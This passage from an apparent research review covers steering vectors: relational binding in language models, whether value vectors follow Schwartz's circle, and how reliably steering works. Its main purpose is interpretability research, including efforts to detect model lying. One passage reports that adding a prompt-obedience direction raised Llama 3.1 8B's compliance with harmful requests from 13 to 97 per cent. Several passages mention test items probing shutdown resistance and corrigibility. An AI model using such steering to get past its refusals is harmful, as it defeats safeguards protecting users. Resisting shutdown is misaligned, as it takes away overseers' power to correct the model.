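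For the errors that remained, Lee, Song and colleagues copied the activation at the second item ("Jane Austen") onto the word "as", which connects the two pairs. This corrected another 25.9 to 38.1 per cent of them, depending on the model. In these cases the information was available but had not reached the place where the model needed it. The figures are for the best combination of layers, so they probably overstate what a combination chosen in advance would achieve. The researchers contrast the models with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but apply it easily once they have found it.

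They also tested analogies between stories, where the wrong option shared more nouns with the original story than the correct one did. They compared the activations of words in two stories and counted the pairs in which each word was the other's closest match. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the models answered correctly, the original story had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story than with the misleading one. When the models answered incorrectly, it had more with the misleading story in most layers. The mutual matches resemble Gentner's one-to-one correspondence, but this correlation does not show that the models use them.

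Behavioural tests show a similar sensitivity to surface features. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and models puzzles. In one, "square" is "C C C", "rectangle" is "c c c" and "circle" is "C C", and the solver must work out what "oval" is. The best models matched people overall, but changing the order of the lines, or adding an irrelevant one such as "pillow" with "A P", affected the models more than it affected people.

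### Names, roles and family trees

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) provide the most direct evidence that models build relational structure. They gave 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships that the statements imply, such as who Carol's grandmother is. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons, interactions in biological networks and equivalence. Models above roughly 10 billion parameters usually answered well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

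Qin and colleagues call their method a mosaic experiment. They record the activations for every token of the two statements at every layer, replace some with activations from a different prompt, and hold the combined set fixed while the model answers a question. Each theory of what the activations contain predicts a different answer.

Suppose the other prompt is "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona", and the researchers replace the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If the model stores a relationship as a tag on a person, the new activations include the tag "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If it stores a role separately from the name that fills it, Eve should take Beth's role, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

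The models answered as if Alice were Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still contained the activations for "Beth has daughter Carol". The role must be something like "the middle person in this family", which links the two statements, because a role such as "daughter in the first statement" could not produce this answer. Such a linking role exists only within a system of relations, so it is closer to what Gentner meant by structure than anything a pair of word vectors can express.

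Qin and colleagues next asked how a name and its role combine. Their parallelogram hypothesis is that the activation for name $n$ in role $r$ is a sum:

$$a(n,r)\approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(r).$$

If so, subtracting the activations for one name in two different roles cancels the name and leaves a role-swap vector,

$$\delta = a(n,r_2)-a(n,r_1)\approx \phi_{\text{role}}(r_2)-\phi_{\text{role}}(r_1),$$

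which should be the same for every name. To test this, they computed $\delta$ from two prompts that put the same person in different roles. Then they took a family with different names, added $\delta$ to the activations of the person in role $r_1$ and subtracted it from those of the person in role $r_2$. The models answered as if the two people had changed places. This held in most of the settings and models.

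The researchers changed the activations and the answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that the word-analogy tests could not provide. The parallelogram appears only when the name stays the same and the role changes. The offset from Alice to Beth equals $\delta$ plus the difference between their names, so offsets between mothers and daughters need not be parallel. For a trait vector, the counterpart would be two activations with identical content that differ only in the trait.

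The role-swap vector transferred to new names, but the prompts in each setting shared a template. Since function vectors changed so much between formats, it would be useful to know whether a role-swap vector from "Alice has daughter Beth" also works on "Beth's mother is called Alice".

Another mosaic experiment tested when a model combines two relationships into a third. The first prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter. The second began "Alice has mother Beth" and continued the same way, which makes Carol Alice's sister. The researchers kept the first statement from the first prompt and took the second statement from the second prompt. If the model had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice while reading, it would answer "sister", as in the second prompt. If it stores each relationship separately and combines them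 when asked, it should answer "granddaughter".

The answers were mostly of the "granddaughter" kind, so the models stored links in pairs and combined them when needed. In some conditions, mainly with family trees, the answers shifted towards the other prompt and sometimes matched it closely. The models therefore also combine some links in advance, and Qin and colleagues do not know what determines when they do this.

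They also found that models use separate stored items to retrieve a role from a name and a name from a role. By editing only the items that lead from the role to the name "Alice", they made models contradict themselves, saying that Beth's mother was Daisy but that Alice's daughter was still Beth. An edit can thus change a model's answers about a relationship in one direction but not the other, so a researcher who tests only one direction could miss the difference.

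*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes two directions in activation space that act like the rows and columns of a grid, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. Moving an activation into another cell changes which attribute the model predicts.

However, the structure depends partly on wording. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) presented 500 family graphs twice, once with ordinary terms such as "mother" and once with invented words that the prompt defined. All four models did better with the ordinary terms when they had to answer without visible reasoning. Allowing them to reason first often narrowed the gap. Qin and colleagues had replaced people's names but kept the familiar words for relationships. Models seem to separate a structure from the people in it more easily than from the words that normally describe it.

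### What a similar test of honesty would require

None of these experiments built a vector for a value. A kinship prompt includes every relationship, so a researcher can change a name without changing a role and check the answer against the family tree. Honesty is harder to test this way because it depends on what the speaker believes, which isn't in the text.

Hernandez and colleagues came closest to observing separately what a model represents and what it outputs. They baited GPT-J into repeating falsehoods, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo, in cases where the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The baited model gave the true answer only 2 per cent of the time. But when they applied the relation's linear map to the activation at the subject, such as "England", the true answer ranked first 54 per cent of the time. The activation still contained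 the fact that the output contradicted. This method needs a linear map that works, which is realistic for capitals but not for CEOs, and even less so for what a listener wants to hear.

The antonym vector suggests how steering might make a model honest even though it adds the same quantity everywhere. An honesty vector could cause later layers to compare what the model believes with what it asserts. If so, adding it should make the model more likely to affirm statements it believes and to deny statements it disbelieves. A vector for agreeing, or for a frank tone, would not have both effects. Adding the vector at successive layers would also help test this explanation, since a vector that relies on later computation should stop working near the end of the network.

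A version of the role-swap test could also use the two engineers who both say "The bridge is safe". The difference between the activations at that sentence should contain the difference between sincerity and lying, along with any traces of what each engineer had seen. A researcher could add this difference to the activations for a doctor who sincerely says that a drug works, and ask the model whether the doctor is lying. If this changed the answer across topics and formats, the model would have a transferable representation of lying.

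In the experiments of Opiełka and colleagues, the vectors that identified a relation most consistently did little to produce the corresponding behaviour, and the vectors that were most effective at producing it depended on the prompt's format. If honesty works the same way, the direction that best detects other speakers' lies may do little to stop the model from lying.

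## Whether value directions are arranged like human values

Psychologists have measured how people's values relate to one another, and researchers can compare a model's value vectors with that arrangement. This gives them a reference for concepts such as kindness and loyalty, which have no right answers of the kind that capitals and family trees have. If the vector for power lies near the vector for achievement and far from the vector for equality, as these values do in people, the vectors probably contain more than accidents of the examples used to make them, though it is harder to say what else they contain.

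### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as goals that guide people across situations, such as security, pleasure or independence. Researchers measure them with a questionnaire of 57 one-sentence portraits, for instance of someone who finds it important to have a good time (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*). Respondents rate how much they resemble each person, and their score for each of 19 values is the average of their ratings on three portraits.

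People who score high on achievement tend to score high on power too, while people who score high on self-direction tend to score lower on conformity. Researchers use these correlations to place values on a two-dimensional map, with compatible values close together and conflicting values far apart. In data from 49 countries, the values form a rough circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

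### Twenty vectors compared with the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors are arranged like human values. Most of their examples came from 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with the values each one expresses. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the positive answer, and had a language model write a negative answer meant to be neutral about the value. For the value of nature, the question might be whether a city should close its centre to cars, with cleaner air as the positive answer and a complaint about cost as the negative one. With 911 more items adapted from psychological questionnaires, the dataset had 26,428 items for 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity. The researchers computed each value's vector from a sample of 200 items.

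The 20 vectors have a good deal in common that has nothing to do with any one value. In most items a person wrote the positive answer and a model wrote the negative one, and many negative answers argue against the conclusion. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore centred the vectors by subtracting their average:

$$\tilde v_b = v_b - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} v_j.$$

If each vector is the sum of a value difference $r_b$ and a shared difference $s$, subtracting the mean vector removes $s$ and leaves $r_b - \bar r$.

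They then computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values. The theory places neighbouring values 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18^\circ k)$. This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities, which is 1 if the pairs come in the predicted order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

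One of the methods they tested, sparse activation steering, relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, each with a positive weight. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

The table gives results for two base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the positive answer for a value when steered towards that value.

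| Source of the vector | Method | Correlation with the circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation with the circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Raw activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Activation differences | Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Activation differences | Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
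| Activation differences | SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Activation differences | ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Optimised for behaviour | BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Optimised for behaviour | OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Optimised for behaviour | COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The gains may not be specific to each value. Centring removes the shared difference $s$ from the comparison with the circle, but the vector that steers the model still contains it. A vector that only shifted the model towards human-written answers and away from machine-written ones would produce a gain for every value.

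### Averaged and optimised vectors

The methods in the middle of the table use the positions of the positive and negative examples in activation space. SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the average difference that contrastive activation addition uses, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path towards the positive examples. The last three methods start from the output. OPT adjusts a vector step by step until adding it makes the positive answers more probable and the negative ones less probable. BiPO is similar but also trains the reversed vector to have the opposite effect. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of training on the positive answers would shift the activations.

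None of the three optimised methods produced vectors with a significant correlation with the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimisation finds shortcuts, which change the answer without using the model's own representation of the value. They stress that these methods steered about as well as the others, which is roughly true on Qwen, but on Llama the three best averaging methods gained more than twice as much as the optimised ones. ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on Llama and still reached a correlation of 0.31, so weak steering alone doesn't erase the pattern, although 0.31 is only slightly higher than the 0.24 for raw activations.

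Vectors optimised separately for neighbouring values may lie far apart even in a model that represents those values neatly, because quite different vectors can steer a model equally well and optimisation may stop at any of them. If the arguments for achievement resemble the arguments for power, however, the averages for the two values will also resemble each other, whatever the model does with those arguments. Part of the contrast between the methods may come from this similarity between the arguments.

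### Larger models and chat models

The arrangement resembles that of human values more closely in larger models. For contrastive activation addition, Abootorabi and colleagues report correlations of 0.25, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grows from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and a rise from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3. Correlations for raw activations in the Qwen3.5 models stayed between 0.16 and 0.22. General ability does not explain the differences between model families, because the much more capable Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38. Small differences between models may mean little, since the same steering method on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in the comparison of methods and 0.37 in the comparison of models.

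Training a model as an assistant weakens the pattern. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive activation addition, from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse activation steering, and from 0.22 to 0.13 for raw activations. This matters in practice because the models people want to make more honest or less sycophantic are nearly always assistants.

However, the circle persists in such models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied instruction-tuned models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and made two difference-of-means vectors for each of ten values. One came from ordinary responses that happened to express the value, and the other from responses to a system prompt that told the model to prioritise it. The researchers then separated what the two vectors shared from what distinguished them.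 The shared parts matched Schwartz's four broad regions fairly well ($R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7) and matched the ten values better than random baselines did. The distinguishing parts did not form a circle.

Those distinguishing parts resembled one another. Subtracting the ordinary vector from the prompted one gave a similar direction for every value, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues suspected that this direction represented obedience to the prompt, so they added it to Llama 3.1 8B while a system prompt urged the model to comply with harmful requests. The success rate on one set of such requests rose from 13 to 97 per cent. This direction is an example of a shared difference $s$. A developer who builds a "tradition" vector from prompted responses may also make the model easier to misuse.

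### What text alone can explain

A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Abootorabi and colleagues reply that Schwartz's circle is an idealisation, and that even human questionnaires recover it only approximately. Data on human conversations in *Value Faces* (2026) support them. The correlation between two values fell from 0.26 for neighbours on the circle to −0.17 for opposites. The rank correlation between similarity and distance on the circle was −0.54, about as strong as the best result for steering vectors.

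The reported significance ($p < 10^{-13}$) is much less informative than it looks because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs. A better test would shuffle the names of the values among the vectors many times and count how often the shuffled names fit the circle as well as the real ones.

Shared examples are a more serious concern. The 9,324 arguments became 25,517 items because many arguments carry several labels. Suppose that a model represents power and achievement along perpendicular directions, but 40 per cent of the arguments for each also express the other. The averages are then (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), whose cosine is

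$$\frac{0.4+0.4}{1+0.16}=0.69.$$

The two value vectors look closely related only because of how people write arguments. Neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values are also the values most likely to share examples. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that when a survey item correlates strongly with two values in the same direction, those values tend to be close together on the circle.

Abootorabi and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap by preferring arguments with a single label, but some values had too few, so only about half of the new examples had one label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.32 for contrastive activation addition. The gap between averaged and optimised vectors remained. The researchers note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute part of the decline to the change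 of sample. But raw averages use the same arguments, so shared labels would inflate their correlation too. Some of the circular arrangement remained after removing part of the overlap, but nobody yet knows how much would remain after removing all of it.

Wording is easier to rule out as an explanation. When a language model paraphrased every question and answer, the correlation for contrastive activation addition stayed at 0.46 on Qwen and 0.49 on Llama. A fresh sample of 200 items per value gave 0.44 and 0.53. Han and colleagues report that vectors from English text also worked in other languages. On a six-point questionnaire, their ordinary vectors raised scores for the intended value by 1.9 points in English, 2.1 in Spanish and 1.3 in Korean. The vectors therefore do not depend on particular English words, but they may still depend on topic, which paraphrasing and translation do not change.

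The topics of the sentences may be enough to arrange values in a circle. Pellert and colleagues gave the 57 questionnaire sentences to text-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector, and subtracted the average vector, much as Abootorabi and colleagues did. In the best model, the similarities between values had a correlation of 0.74 with those in human answers, which accounts for 55 per cent of the variation. No human ratings were used to produce these vectors. The questionnaire is public, so it may have been in the models' training data, but Pellert and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

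The pattern also appears in what models write. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted models with different values to simulate populations, and their questionnaire answers formed the usual circle. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) found that correlations between values were human-like under some prompts but much less so under others. A model that knows what value words mean can evidently reproduce the circle in several ways, so finding it among steering vectors is weak evidence that they represent anything deeper than those meanings.

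Two results seem to favour a deeper explanation, but neither is conclusive. In Abootorabi and colleagues' data, subtracting the negative examples improved the fit from 0.22 for raw activations to 0.46. If the topic of the question were responsible, subtraction should have weakened the pattern, because the positive and negative examples answer the same question. However, the average cosines of closely related and opposing values differed by only 0.0009 in the raw activations, compared with 0.39 for contrastive activation addition. A difference this small is typical of vectors that share a large common component, so the baseline may be too low if the researchers did not centre the raw activations.

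The other result comes from *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), which used Schwartz's circle to help a classifier decide which values a sentence expresses. The true circle made the predicted sets of values more coherent, but a random order or a network of labels that occur together did not. This suggests that the circle holds information beyond which labels occur together. But the paper defined coherence by Schwartz's theory, which gave the true circle an obvious advantage.

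### Moral foundations

To see whether the result was specific to Schwartz's theory, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated it with Moral Foundations Theory. Their version divides moral concerns into an individualising family (care and equality) and a binding family (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). They built 200 examples for each of the six foundations and subtracted the average cosine similarity between families from the average within families. The difference was 0.04 to 0.10 for vectors from activation differences, about 0.001 for raw activations, and −0.03 to 0.03 for optimised vectors.

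The averaged vectors do better on these measures, but six foundations are too few for a strong test. There are only 15 ways to choose which two form the smaller family, so even if the real division fitted best, an exact permutation test would give a $p$-value of 1/15, or about 0.07.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found no sign of the two families in three OLMo base models. He trained a linear probe for each foundation on moral sentences and closely matched neutral ones, then compared the probes' directions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, care and sanctity appeared in the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, although the theory puts them in different families. He suggests that the arrangement reflects the training text. He used an older list of foundations, with three in each family, and his test had the same weakness as the earlier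 one because its smallest possible $p$-value was 0.10. The two studies' results conflict, and both used too few foundations to settle the question.

### From similar directions to side effects

The arrangement of the vectors matters for controlling a model mainly if it predicts side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured how often the model then chose the positive answers for the other 19. Some vectors steer strongly whatever the target, and some targets are easy to raise, so they subtracted the vector's average and the target's average from each result. If the arrangement does predict side effects, the remainder should be positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposing ones.

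For vectors computed from activation differences, the remaining effect tended to shrink with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For optimised vectors, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. That description is too strong because, once the average rise is subtracted, a negative number may mean only that a value gained less than the others. Suppose steering towards achievement raises the score for power by 12 points and for universalism by 4, and the average rise is 8. After the subtraction, power has +4 and universalism has −4, although both rose. The test questions also come from the same collection as the training examples, so labels shared by neighbouring values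 could produce both similar vectors and apparent transfer between those values. The researchers tested on only 20 of each value's 200 items, so a single answer can change an individual result by five points.

They also tested whether fit to the circle predicts transfer better than steering strength does. Across seven methods and two models, the rank correlation with their main measure of transfer was 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for steering strength, measured as the gain on the target value. With only 14 observations, that difference is negligible. On a second measure of transfer, which leaves out the size of the effects, the correlation for fit was higher by 0.18.

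Steering vectors with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits of software agents, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine above 0.09, but steering with them changed overlapping behaviours. Later layers can merge separate directions, and a comparison at one layer will not show this.

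In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects of steering through questionnaire answers rather than by comparing directions. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT questionnaires covering 17 values, under 100 fictional roles and with 25 sparse-autoencoder features strengthened a hundredfold. They used a standard algorithm to infer a causal graph from the answers, with arrows from each value to the values it seems to influence, and had GPT-4o draw a second graph from Schwartz's theory and common sense. The researchers then tested both graphs on new roles and questions. When steering changed one value, they recorded how often the values downstream of it in each graph also changed, and how often the other values did.

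| Model and method of steering | Learned graph: marked values that changed | Learned graph: unmarked values that changed | Theory graph: marked values that changed | Theory graph: unmarked values that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

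The learned graph had some power to predict which values would change. The theory graph did worse than chance, since the values it marked changed less often than the ones it left unmarked. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human ones.

This is only limited evidence against the circle. Schwartz's theory describes which values go together, not which ones cause others, so GPT-4o had to invent the causal arrows. The 17 "values" also included anxiety disorder and social cynicism, which have no place on the circle, and the scores didn't reflect whether a value rose or fell, which is the main thing the circle predicts. The finding is more narrowly that measurements on a particular model predicted the side effects of steering it better than a language model's reading of the theory did.

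### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Another approach is to decompose a steering vector and check whether it contains the concept it is supposed to represent. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four steering methods and five layers. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching sparse-autoencoder feature should be among the vector's largest components. The matching feature appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance for any method at any layer.

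Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to align mostly with features for formatting and syntax, which suggests that shared surface differences can outweigh the concept in averaged vectors. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most and were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts. This agrees with what Abootorabi and colleagues found for optimised vectors.

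But *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) had already shown that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this task. An autoencoder is trained on whole activations and includes constants that compensate for what all activations have in common. Subtraction removes those common parts from a steering vector, so the constants dominate the decomposition. Mayne and colleagues decomposed a corrigibility vector and, as a check, a vector of zeros. The strongest feature was the same for both, with a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

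Autoencoders also allow only positive amounts of each feature, while a steering vector has to reduce some features and increase others. About half of the features that responded to the corrigibility prompts were stronger on the negative side, and the autoencoder gave these a value of zero. Comparing a vector with each feature's direction would avoid the problem with the constants, but a concept might still be spread over several features. We would expect a recovery rate at the level of chance whether steering vectors lack the concept or the decomposition fails to find it. Shukla's result therefore casts doubt on how researchers interpret steering vectors, but it does not prove that the vectors lack the concept.

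Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting. Sparse activation steering does this, and it gave the best fit to the circle on Qwen, but not on Llama.

### Similarities between values and relations within a situation

Even a perfect match with the circle would not show that the vectors represent relations in Gentner's sense. Suppose that each value's vector measures only two things about a text: how much it talks about novelty as opposed to order, and how much it talks about oneself as opposed to other people. Give the value at angle $\theta$ on the circle the vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The similarity of two values is then

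$$\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2+\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2=\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

which is exactly what the theory predicts. Two topics would be enough for a correlation of 1.

To separate topic from value, researchers would need examples in which the two conflict. For instance, "We have always done it this way, and that is why we should stop" uses the language of tradition to argue against it. A vector for valuing tradition should respond differently to this sentence and to a sincere defence of custom, while a vector for talking about tradition would respond to both. Researchers cannot use paraphrases to tell these vectors apart, because paraphrasing preserves both the topic and the position.

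Honesty is not one of the 20 values. The closest are objectivity, defined as the pursuit of truth, and dependability, which includes being trustworthy. Sycophancy resembles interpersonal conformity, the wish not to upset other people. A model's directions for all of these values could be arranged as the values are in humans, and the model could still have no direction for whether a speaker believes what they assert.

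## How reliably one steering vector works across inputs and tasks

A steering vector can raise a model's average score for a trait while shifting many individual answers in the wrong direction. Panickssery and colleagues had mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how the effect varies across inputs, and later work on reliability largely builds on their results.

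### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to make steering vectors for 40 behaviours in two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the behaviours come from a public collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models. These behaviours include religious and political views, personality traits and risky tendencies such as resisting shutdown. Each question has two answers, labelled A and B or Yes and No, one of which shows the behaviour.

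For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-).$$

Here $y^+$ is the token for that answer and $y^-$ is the token for the other one. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

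Steerability varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. A vector with no systematic effect would also push about half of the inputs each way, so the shape of the distribution is more informative than this share alone. For corrigibility, the effects formed a single cluster around a positive value. For the preference for immediate rewards, they formed two clusters. For some behaviours with two clusters, one lay below zero, so the vector worked on one kind of question and had the opposite effect on another.

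The answer token explains part of this. Tan and colleagues assigned the letters at random, so the answer that showed the behaviour was A about as often as B. The vectors still worked better with one letter than the other, B for corrigibility and A for a behaviour concerning self-awareness. On Yes/No questions, they generally worked better when the answer that showed the behaviour was Yes. Models' tendency to choose a particular letter does not explain these differences, because it is present with and without steering and therefore cancels out of the slope.

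Suppose that adding a vector favours the trait answer by $t$ and also favours A over B by $c$. The total effect is $t + c$ when the trait answer is A and $t - c$ when it is B. With $t = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, these are 1.5 and −0.5. If each letter is the trait answer equally often, the average effect is a modest 0.5, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable and the effects form two clusters. Balancing how often the trait answer is A or B removes the difference between the letters from the vector, but later layers can still turn the vector into a preference for one letter.

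The bias towards Yes resembles the earlier example in which an "honesty vector" was really a direction for affirming. For some behaviours, letters and Yes/No answers explained much of the variation between inputs. For others, most of the variation remained unexplained, so other properties of the questions must also matter.

### Behaviours, datasets and added instructions

The behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. But each behaviour had only one dataset, so the result cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the questions used to test it. Corrigibility might be easy to steer because models represent it as a direction, or because nearly all of its questions ask for consent to a change of goals. A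 second, independently written set of questions for each behaviour would help distinguish these explanations. Tan and colleagues leave open whether some behaviours were hard to steer because their datasets were small or poor, because the models lack a linear representation of them, or because one name covers several distinct behaviours.

They also tested the vectors after adding an instruction to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with the changed prompts correlated with steerability with the original ones (0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback because steering is meant to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

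This test changes the instructions but keeps the questions, topics and answer format. It therefore shows whether a vector still works against a contrary instruction, but gives much less evidence about whether the vector represents a relation that holds when the questions, topics or format change. Tan and colleagues make a related point about the linear representation hypothesis, which is that almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region. A vector could therefore succeed on familiar prompts even if the relevant direction changes from one region of activation space to another.

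### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun asked whether the training activations can be used to predict how well a vector will work. He used 36 of the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, making each vector from 250 pairs of prompts and testing it on 500 other questions. On average, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

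One of his two predictors is offset agreement, the average cosine between the offsets $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$. The other is separability. He projected every activation onto the line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, then compared the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

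Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group along the line. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a cut-off halfway between their means misclassifies 31 per cent of the activations when $d' = 1$ and 2 per cent when $d' = 4$.

Across the 36 behaviours, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with every measure of success. Behaviours with more parallel offsets, or better separated groups, had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two predictors also correlated with each other.

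Braun's data on the lengths of the offsets give an idea of how parallel they were. For the most steerable behaviours, an offset was typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The averaging explains the difference, because offsets that point in different directions partly cancel. If all the offsets had the same length $L$, the agreement would be

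$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{d_i\cdot v}{L\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{v\cdot v}{L\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L},$$

which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable. The average cosine between two offsets is roughly the square of this, or 0.25 and below 0.06. These figures are roughly comparable to the ones for inflections and relations of meaning in word2vec. The spaces are too different for an exact comparison, but even the behaviours that steer best have offsets that are mostly specific to the individual question.

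Within each behaviour, the lengths clustered around one value, and their relative spread was similar for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. This helps rule out the explanation that some inputs need a much larger push than others, so that a single strength suits few of them. Braun therefore attributes most of the unreliability to inconsistent direction.

He also projected the activations onto directions learned by two standard classifiers trained to separate the groups. Along these directions, the groups hardly overlapped, even for the least steerable behaviours. But the classifiers had learned from these same 1,000 activations, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any division of them, including a random one. Showing that the model represents those behaviours linearly, and that the difference of means misses the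 right direction, would therefore require testing the classifiers on activations they had not seen.

### Why agreement does not show pairing consistency

A surface difference shared across pairs can also produce high offset agreement, so high agreement does not establish pairing consistency. Braun did not compare the real pairs with shuffled ones. Separability does not establish pairing consistency either, because $d'$ treats the positive and negative activations as two separate groups and its value does not depend on how they are paired.

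The shuffle test would probably give a good score on these prompts, but the score would mean little. Two matched prompts contain the same question and differ only in the final answer, so the real pairs would pass because subtraction cancels the question, just as "French" cancels from Paris minus France. A shuffled offset would also contain the difference between two questions, so it would almost certainly be less parallel to the others.

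A more informative control would be modeled on the nonsense relations that Fournier and colleagues built from word pairs. A researcher could keep the prompt pairs intact but choose the "positive" answer by a rule unrelated to the trait, such as taking the longer option. If the resulting offsets agreed with each other as well as the real ones do, the agreement among the real offsets would not be evidence about the trait.

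### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun also tested whether better training prompts make better vectors. He varied three components: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five example questions with answers, and the final answer, which the prompt either includes or leaves for the model to produce. At least one component is needed to distinguish the positive prompt from the negative one, so there are seven combinations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on these experiments, shows a corrigibility prompt with all three. It tells the model to answer as someone willing to accept changes to its core goals, gives five examples of such answers, and ends with a new question and the letter of the corrigible answer.

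The seven vectors for a behaviour, one from each prompt type, often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and were highest between prompt types that combined the final answer with instructions or examples. Yet all seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Each type pushed between 29 and 43 per cent of test inputs the wrong way.

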